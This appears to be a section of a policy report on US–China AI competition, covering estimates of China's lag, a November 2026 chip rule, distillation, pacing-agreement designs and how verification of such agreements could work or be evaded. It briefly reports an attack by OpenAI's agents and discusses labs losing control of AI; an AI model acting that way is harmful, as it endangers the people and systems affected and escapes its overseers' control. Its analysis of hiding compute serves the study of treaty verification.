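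The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American ones that were only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, including two whose questions are not public. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics (97% against 100% on one test) but scored 44% against 78% on CAISI's private software test. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

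CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag also depends on which Chinese model it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, a level American developers had reached eight and a half months earlier, so the two organisations agree about that model. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek's model, scored 151.0, a level American developers had passed only five months earlier. A difference of less than two points, within the margin of error, changed the lag by more than three months.

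By summer, estimates of China's lag had shrunk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed on par with an American model from six months earlier, and on cyber tasks with one from four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, which measured only cyber tasks, put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

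Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding and finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted 49 days between the releases of Opus 4.8 and K3 but doubted that K3 had caught up. On Epoch's index, K3 scored 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. At the usual rate of progress, that gap equals a little over four months.

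K3 did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 software flaws to exploit, and it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The American lead would therefore look larger to a government worried about cyberattacks than to a company buying a coding assistant.

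Scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. K3's score on Epoch's index was also about 3% below Fable 5's, but that meant a lag of more than four months. Mint reported that CSIS, the Washington think tank, described Chinese models in July as "only months, not years" behind. That description agrees with every estimate above but is too vague to help a negotiator.

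Since then the gap has probably widened. K3 fell from third to ninth in the ranking of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, between July and mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, though the company had recently changed its method. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but that is partly a forecast of what American restrictions will do. Earlier assessments of the trend also conflicted. In May, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's data showed the gap widening while Artificial Analysis's data showed it holding steady.

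Most of these estimates of the lag fall between four and nine months. Nearly all the estimates compare released models, so they could miss a stronger model that a company keeps for its own research.

### The rule on overseas data centres

American chip controls are meant to keep China behind whether or not anyone slows down. Before November 2026, exporters already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a Chinese company could rent computing power from a foreign data centre that had bought the chips legally.

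The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November restricts that rental. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about two years to repeat one of the largest Chinese training runs so far (2 × 10^25 FLOP). A company that stayed below the threshold could still do a lot of useful work, but it could hardly train a frontier model.

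Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to rent 2,000 H100s to Alibaba. Its supplier would need a licence before shipping the chips. If the chips were already in Japan, the data centre would need US permission before renting them to Alibaba. It could not avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked sites or renting through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the US government will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

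The rule took effect on 19 November and gave existing arrangements 90 days to obtain licences. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report on them. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights.

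China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm. Xi still sought coordination with Trump on AI risks despite the dispute.

American chip controls may already be working. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed some releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which could make the controls less effective in a few years. Amodei's plan would keep the controls in place during a slowdown.

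### How much China learns from American models

China may also owe part of its progress to distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains.

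*GLM-5.3*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, also argues that Chinese progress is "really not a distillation story". Z.ai's model beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third as many parameters, and it beat the best American models on some. Copying alone would not easily produce these results, although a developer can learn from another company's model and then improve on it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American developers try to block dangerous cyber answers, which leaves fewer of them to copy. But putting less effort into cyber training would produce the same weakness.

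Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. If Chinese progress now slows, that would be some evidence that copying mattered, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of the November chip rule.

### Five designs in numbers

Suppose the best American model scores 160 on Epoch AI's index and China is four months behind. Suppose also that both countries gain 14 points a year, the rate at which the frontier has advanced since September 2024, according to Epoch. Four months of progress is then about 4.7 points, so the best Chinese model scores about 155.3.

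The example treats each country as a single developer that makes steady progress and obeys any agreement. It assumes that the index measures the abilities that matter and that neither country learns from the other. After one year the scores would be:

| Design | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 174 | 169.3 | US ahead by 4.7 points, or four months |
| Equal freeze | 160 | 155.3 | US ahead by 4.7 points |
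| Ceiling at the present American level | 160 | 160 | Parity from month four |
| Both halve their speed | 167 | 162.3 | US ahead by 4.7 points, or eight months |
| Only the US pauses | 160 | 169.3 | China ahead by 9.3 points |

The Chinese objection is right about the equal freeze, because China would reach 160 four months after the freeze ended, 16 months after the United States did. It is also right about halving both countries' speeds, which would double the lag to eight months. But a ceiling, which is another kind of slowdown, would end the American lead.

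If the United States paused and China did not, China would catch up in four months. A three-month pause would cut the American lead to 1.2 points, or about one month.

These results are sensitive to the size of the gap. In Epoch's comparison for 2026, open-weight models were four months behind but trailed by 8 points on average, because the frontier had risen unusually fast. If China started 8 points behind and gained 14 points a year, it would need almost seven months to reach a fixed American level.

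### If China learns from American models

Suppose four of China's 14 points a year come from studying American models, by distillation or by reading what American developers publish. The figure of four is invented, because nobody has measured this well. If the United States stopped this learning and there were no agreement, the gap would grow from 4.7 to 8.7 points in a year. China would then be more than seven months behind, so an equal freeze would leave it better off than continuing the race.

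A freeze would then have to cover distillation as well as large training runs. Otherwise China could keep gaining four points a year by distilling existing American models and catch up in about 14 months.

If an agreement halved both countries' rates of progress, the gap would stay at 4.7 points. But if it halved only the computing power each country uses for its own research, China would gain five points a year from its research and could still gain four from learning from American models. China would then gain nine points a year and the United States seven, so China would catch up in a little over two years.

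If the United States paused alone, China would still catch up in about four months, but it would then have no better model to learn from. After a year, China would lead by 6.7 points instead of 9.3.

### If AI speeds up American research

AI could also help the leader more than the follower. CFR suggests that the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to build their next models. Suppose using AI this way raises American progress to 20 points a year while China stays at 14. Without an agreement, the gap would grow to 10.7 points after one year, a lead of more than six months, and to 16.7 points after two.

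In that case a freeze would keep China from falling further behind. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement that held both countries to 14 points a year would do the same while letting both keep advancing. The claim that a slowdown locks in America's lead is weakest here, because the United States would end up further ahead in a race than under the agreement.

The Decoder reports that Chinese developers say their models speed up research too. If both countries reached 20 points a year, the gap would stay at 4.7 points and the lag would shrink to less than three months. So China's interest in a speed limit depends on whether it expects to automate research as well as the Americans do. Its shortage of chips suggests this would be difficult, since automated researchers need computing power to run experiments.

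Beijing's objection to a freeze would also be stronger if it were based on computing power. If American companies kept adding chips during the freeze while export controls stopped Chinese companies from doing the same, the United States could surge ahead when the freeze ended, even though the index would have shown a steady gap until then. A fair freeze would therefore need to limit new computing capacity, or at least set rules for how both countries could use it afterwards.

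### Which designs each government could accept

If both governments cared only about the gap between them, no agreement could leave both better off than racing, because any reduction in the gap would help China and hurt the United States by the same amount. For an agreement to benefit both, they would also need to share a fear of what faster AI might do, or find something else to trade.

Washington would most easily accept an equal freeze or equal cuts in speed, because both preserve its lead in points. Even these might not satisfy the Trump administration. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and nobody had a clear answer. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV.

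Qian argues that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data would not turn a modest American slowdown into a Chinese lead. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cheap power can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. These are good reasons not to expect China to get far ahead, but it could still catch up during a long American pause, even at a slower pace.

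Beijing would prefer a cap on AI capabilities at the current US level, or an American pause that places no obligations on China. Washington would almost certainly reject such a pause. A cap is more promising, provided Washington believes that models above it would be too dangerous even under American control.

If the two governments set the ceiling higher, at 167, American developers would reach it after six months and Chinese developers after ten. The United States would keep its full lead for six months and lose it over the next four. China would know that the gap would close, and the United States would gain time to prepare. The two governments would still have to agree on what happens after month ten, when neither country would be ahead.

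The other serious candidate, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would preserve the current American lead while preventing the larger one that China might fear. Beijing could accept this if it compared the limit with a race it expected to lose, but not if it insisted on parity. A US administration that wants the largest possible lead would be reluctant to give up the chance to pull further ahead. Of the designs considered here, I expect this one to require the smallest concessions from both governments, provided that American research is accelerating faster than Chinese research.

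The chip rule could help in negotiations. Washington has bargained with export controls before. After trade talks with China, it suspended a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Since officials review licences for overseas computing case by case, they could let Chinese companies rent more chips to run existing models while refusing applications to train larger ones. China would benefit economically in return for a limit on frontier training. But the same chips can be used for both running and training models, so Washington would need to know how Chinese customers were using them.

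### When second place is the better outcome

China could also be worse off reaching parity in a dangerous race than staying four months behind in a safe one. Let *S* be China's loss from staying second under an agreement, compared with the position it would otherwise have reached. Let *C* be its loss from a catastrophe, and *p* the amount by which the agreement reduces the probability of one. China gains from the agreement if *p × C* is greater than *S*. If a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad for China as staying second, the agreement only has to reduce the risk by more than two percentage points for China to gain.

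China would also suffer if an American laboratory lost control of its AI. Because China is behind, it has little say over how careful that laboratory is, and racing harder would probably make the Americans less careful. An agreement might be China's only way to influence them. This argument should carry some weight with the Chinese government, which says AI must always remain under human control.

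A Chinese security official who shares Chen Yixin's worry about American cyber models might answer that staying second could be disastrous too. If it were half as bad as a catastrophe, the agreement would have to cut the risk by more than 50 percentage points, which hardly anyone could promise. But this official should fear a growing American lead even more than a fixed one. If China expects to fall further behind without an agreement, then *S* is negative, and China would gain from a freeze even if the freeze didn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

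## Whether China could enforce a slowdown and prove it

A pacing agreement would require Beijing to make Chinese companies obey it and to convince other governments that they were obeying. China's record suggests that it could stop a few large laboratories from training bigger models. Proving this to outsiders would be much harder, because a government strong enough to halt its companies could also hide a project of its own. Whether verification is possible depends greatly on how small a violation inspectors would have to catch. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was therefore too sweeping when he said, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

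### When Beijing gives an order

People who believe that an authoritarian state can simply order a halt can point to China in 2021. In April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. From late July regulators approved no new video games for almost nine months, and from September they limited players under 18 to three hours of online games in a normal week. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its domestic games that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Some children had presumably switched to adults' accounts, which would exaggerate the fall, but Tencent still changed its products within weeks.

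Companies also obeyed in 2023, when they waited months for approval to release generative AI products. They released several major products once the rules took effect that August, according to The Standard. In both cases, companies needed official permission to reach their customers, and anyone with a phone could see whether they had complied. A training run has no customers, so Beijing would have to look for violations itself.

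The ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because it was an order to switch off computers. Miners earn bitcoins by running specialised machines that solve numerical puzzles. Researchers at Cambridge University estimate each country's share of this work from location data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines. China's share was as high as 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to Caixin Global (2021). CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives 34.3% for June 2021, the month of the crackdown, and zero for July, but by September the reported share was back at 22.3%.

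Neither the zero nor the sudden recovery is believable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. Many probably kept mining through the summer while making their machines appear to be abroad, then took fewer precautions as they grew more confident. The ban also doesn't explain the whole decline, since Rauchs (2021) found that China's share was already falling sharply before June.

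The shares also understate how much mining survived, because miners elsewhere were adding machines. Cambridge's figures imply that reported mining in China was about 41 exahashes per second in June 2021, when the ban began, and about 40 in January 2022, when China's share was 21.1%. (An exahash is a quintillion guesses at the puzzle.) June was already a low starting point, though, because Beijing had announced its campaign in May.

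The miners survived by spreading out across small sites, often using off-grid electricity, which they could do because mining machines have little need to communicate with each other. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, usually for months. Only a handful of Chinese companies have the chips and staff to do it, and the government knows who they are. Beijing should therefore find it easier to halt frontier training than Bitcoin mining. But if an agreement also covered small clusters, as the draft treaty would by requiring monitoring of any with more than 16 H100 chips, Beijing would again have to find small, scattered sites.

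### Local governments, foreign data centres and the state itself

Local officials could weaken a halt, because a data centre brings investment and tax revenue to their own city, while everyone shares the benefits of a safer world. In 2023 a court sentenced a former Party chief of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. His offences included helping a Bitcoin mining company. The case shows that a local official did protect a miner and that Beijing can punish this severely, though the punishment came only after years of mining.

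With AI, the temptation would be greater in some places. Local governments have already built data centres that nobody needed, and a halt at the big laboratories would leave the operators of those centres with even more idle chips. An operator might rent them to a developer without checking closely what they were used for. A frontier developer probably could not hide a very large training run this way, but it could run experiments.

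Beijing may also lack the expertise to recognise a violation, such as a laboratory continuing to automate its research after a ministry has ordered it to stop. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the government has sent CAC and NDRC representatives to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But several agencies share oversight, and some have too few technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand a company's internal logs or access to its strongest models.

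Some Chinese companies train AI models abroad. Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers foreign providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Beijing could order Moonshot's managers in China to stop, but a Chinese inspector has no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. American export licences could provide some of the missing oversight. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need US permission to continue after 17 February 2027. The US government will then know more about Moonshot's foreign training than Chinese inspectors could easily find out.

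Controlling chips may even slow a laboratory more reliably than ordering it to slow down. A source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, because it could not make up the shortfall inside China.

Beijing may find the state itself hardest to restrain. If the leadership signed an agreement and then let a military or intelligence laboratory continue the restricted work, Chinese courts and newspapers probably wouldn't expose it. None of the precedents covers this case, because in 2021 and 2023 the government was restraining private companies and wanted its orders to succeed.

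### What outsiders would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the training it declared, that the resulting model meets the agreed rules, that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared, and that no large collection of chips is hidden elsewhere. A country can cheat by evading only the weakest of these checks, so excellent inspections at declared sites achieve little if it can hide another site.

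Several methods help with these tasks:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that leave the monitored supply chain | Chips sold or smuggled before it started | Factory and sales records |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and activity between visits | Entry to the building |
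| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | None |
| Power records | Large, steady use of electricity | Off-grid sites, and the difference between AI and other industry | Help from electricity companies |
| Checks on chip use | Undeclared work on known chips | Hidden chips, and research that looks like permitted use | Devices on site; code, data and models |
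| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Projects run by a few loyal people | Safe contact with staff |

A chip register could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after a better search.

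A complete register would be harder to keep because China makes some of its own AI chips. The more Z.ai and DeepSeek switch to Huawei's processors, the less of their computing a register kept in Taiwan would cover, and foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the rest. American chip controls encourage that switch, so over time they may make Chinese computing harder to count.

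Governments could test some checks before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres and short-notice requests that a buyer return particular chips. A buyer that had secretly passed the chips on would struggle to return them. The same methods could later monitor an AI agreement, but they only detect violations, and someone would still have to punish them.

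### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites can find big data centres without anyone's permission. A site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same sort of coolers as a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely here on a single study. Its automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and none of the smaller ones, though intelligence agencies can probably do better.

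Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do chemical plants and Bitcoin mines. Inspectors can use the records to decide where to look, if the site takes its power from the grid and the electricity company cooperates.

Deliberate hiding makes all this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that even a training run on 100,000 chips under the sea would be technically feasible, but that the machines would be very hard to maintain. Mines would be easier to work in, and an ordinary industrial building would be easiest of all, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

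Whether this matters depends on the cap. Proposals for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a cheat runs H100s at 40% of their peak speed and wants to break the cap within a month:

| Cap on a training run | H100s needed | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 1,000 | Probably not by satellite |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000 | Probably, unless someone has hidden it well |
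| 10^26 FLOP | About 100,000 | Very likely, though not certainly |

A cheat who trained for a year would need fewer chips. About 8,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, five times the compute of the largest Chinese training runs so far. So Sacks is largely right about a strict cap, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, unless inspectors know where nearly all the chips are. His argument is weaker for a high cap, especially one that lasts only a few months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips because they think finding rogue data centres would be difficult.

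Better algorithms will make the problem worse, because they will let smaller clusters produce the same capability. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed cap can prevent dangerous models indefinitely. Verification could still give governments time to prepare defences.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count chips, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes visits as feasible now and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The agency combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. But visits require many staff and don't provide continuous monitoring, and a company could change its software before inspectors arrive.

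Baker and colleagues describe a more continuous check. Roughly, it would work like this:

1. The company declares a training run and supplies the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model in a protected form.
2. Inspectors rerun parts of the training on a small computer cluster that both countries have secured. If the results don't match, the declaration was false.
3. Sensors in the data centre measure power use or the data passing between chips. From this, inspectors estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared run accounts for only half of it, the company has to explain the rest.
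4. The secured cluster reports only a short result, such as pass or fail, so the other country doesn't get the model.

Parts of this technology exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a confidential safety evaluation with Anthropic. But engineers still have to build or test much of the rest, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Security features inside the chips also raise a problem of trust. Washington would worry that Huawei had built chips that misreport their work, and Beijing would have the same worry about Nvidia.

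The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This makes the treaty less dependent on immature technology, but it would be expensive because companies would lose the use of chips that serve hospitals and banks if nobody could prove those chips weren't also training a forbidden model.

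A speed limit on recursive self-improvement may require the smallest concessions from both governments, but it would be one of the hardest designs to verify. A limit on AI-automated research is harder to check than a cap on training because an AI system that designs experiments for its successor is running an existing model, which most agreements would permit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a related trick, in which a country develops forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them in an approved training run at a monitored site. Inspectors could review the code for unfamiliar methods, but they would have to understand the newest ideas in the field and keep them secret.

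Whistleblowers could expose a forbidden experiment without any new technology, and the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved. But a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project could be prosecuted for espionage. For whistleblowing to work, Beijing would have to give its citizens a protected way to report violations to outsiders, which would be an extraordinary concession.

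### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted foreign inspections when they covered limited activities and other countries accepted them too. International inspectors visit its declared chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997. It has also opened some civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require this of recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces near their shared borders and to allow mutual inspections.

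China has been much more guarded about its nuclear weapons. It has never let another country inspect its arsenal, and it refused to join American and Russian arms-control talks, arguing that both countries had far more warheads. During the nuclear test ban negotiations in the 1990s, it opposed letting one country's intelligence trigger an inspection of another. In 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

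With frontier AI, as with nuclear weapons, the weaker side often has more to lose from openness, because an inspection can reveal how weak it is. An accurate count of China's chips would help American officials decide which exports to restrict next, so Beijing would probably want some protection against that use before it agreed to a register. If American satellites found a suspicious building in Guizhou, Beijing could also revive its old objection to inspections based on foreign intelligence.

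The Standard reports that China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors Anthropic wants inside AI companies. CAC officials may inspect training data and algorithms, but they answer to the Chinese government, so their approval would not reassure Washington much. The two governments reached an understanding in November that humans must be involved in major military decisions. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

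The subject isn't taboo in China, however. In late November Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on checking each other's AI commitments. They discuss direct oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure, which they say vary in maturity, and want the two countries to develop tools that both can trust. A jointly designed device would be easier for Beijing to accept than an American one, but letting someone install it in Alibaba's data centre would be a much bigger step than agreeing on a design.

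### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to private computers in any country. Beijing could order Moonshot to take Kimi K3 off its website and order Chinese platforms to delete it, but neither order would remove a copy in Brazil. Moonshot couldn't switch that copy off remotely either, because the model runs without contacting the company.

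So an agreement can only prevent the release of new open models, not recall those already published. Users could keep improving the published models during a pause, since adapting existing weights takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Inspectors looking for huge training runs would miss this work. If later research showed that a published model could do something dangerous after modest changes, China and the United States couldn't withdraw that capability, even if both had fully complied with the agreement.

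Open weights make one kind of checking easier. Foreign testers can download a Chinese model, measure its size and test what it can do without asking Beijing, whereas a closed model's owner decides who may examine it. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. A ban on open releases would hide more of what Chinese laboratories can do and leave defenders with fewer models to use.

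Beijing has considered tighter limits anyway. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The draft export rules that followed in October were milder toward open weights, and it is unclear whether the accompanying registration requirement applies to publishing weights.

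Registration would be a useful start on a list of frontier models for an agreement, because officials would learn which companies have very large models and who wants them. But it would cover only exports, so a laboratory would not have to register a model that it kept in China or one whose weights were already public. Companies also register a model after training it, whereas a pacing agreement would need notice beforehand. The commerce ministry has no duty to share the list with foreigners.

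The draft may even have encouraged faster releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish very large models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public are exempt. A long gap between announcing a pacing agreement and starting it would create the same incentive, so negotiators would have to avoid one.

A better list would begin with computing power. Beijing could require developers to report any planned training run above an agreed size, much as the EU does. It could then add the finished model to the list, whether or not the model leaves the country. Inspectors could compare the reports with the chips and electricity each company used.

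### The same tests for the United States

Washington would find it harder than Beijing to order a halt. It has no general power to stop a training run, and a company could challenge an order in court. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Washington has nevertheless created a de facto licensing system by using export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom. That gives it some of the power over releases that Beijing has. A company could still train a model and use it internally, so both governments would need new rules to slow research.

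Most of the White House accord would be unenforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies writes that such agreements must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Apart from a promise to meet regularly and set standards, the accord says only what its signatories "believe" each company "should" do, so nobody could prove that a company had violated the rest. Congress could pass a stronger law, but Beijing would wonder whether it would survive the next election.

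American agencies also have few ways to check. No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Delo puts the annual budget of CAISI, the main federal testing centre, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident channel with China also depends on information that companies don't have to provide, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described it as not yet operational in mid-November. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large developers report serious incidents.

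On the other hand, outsiders can learn more about American companies. Building permits, court cases and company accounts reveal where data centres are and who pays for them. Journalists can publish leaks, and an employee who reports a secret training run has far better legal protection than one in China, so an American company would take a greater risk by hiding a project. This openness helps less with classified government programmes, which Beijing would surely ask about.

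Chinese inspectors would also need to enter American data centres. American companies own the models that China most wants to learn from, and US agencies have accused Chinese developers of extracting those models' capabilities. Washington would therefore be reluctant to admit Chinese engineers or install devices they had helped design. If it insisted on checking Alibaba's chips but refused access to OpenAI's, it would be asking China for a kind of trust that, according to Sacks, the United States can't give China.

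The American lead in chips creates another problem. If each country hid 1% of its AI chips, China would hide about 11,000 of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to it. If American companies owned ten million, the United States would hide 100,000, enough to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a month. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand closer inspection of American computing than it accepts for its own, or at least a limit on hidden chips set as a number rather than a percentage.

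## What China and other states have agreed so far

No agreement between China and another government limits how fast anyone may develop AI or how capable a model may become. Since 2023 Beijing has promised, though not in a treaty, to cooperate on research into AI risks, talk with Washington, set up a line for warnings about serious incidents, and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Text or meeting | Parties | What they committed to do |
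|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Cooperate on research into frontier AI risks and keep meeting |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | China and the United States | Nothing in writing |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | China and the United States | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on AI | UN member states | Set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue |
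| May 2026 | Beijing summit | China and the United States | Hold a government dialogue on AI |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | China and partner countries | Cooperate on AI development and governance |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | China and the United States | Meet again by November and set up an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | China and the United States | By the American account only, keep humans involved in military decisions |

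### The record before 2026

At Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They encouraged developers to explain how they would measure and reduce the risks, but left each country to choose its own rules. China signed the declaration, which shows that it is willing to discuss catastrophic risk with other governments. It did not sign the ministers' statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a broad statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

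Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It sets out Chinese policy and binds no one, so it doesn't count as an agreement.

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement.

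Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is the most specific limit on AI that Beijing has accepted jointly with Washington, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could honour it while training a model of any size.

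### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. Four days after the visit ended, Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026).

Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington advertised deals, while Beijing advertised a doctrine for the relationship. Both used the term "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*,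 a DigiChina forum of specialists, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

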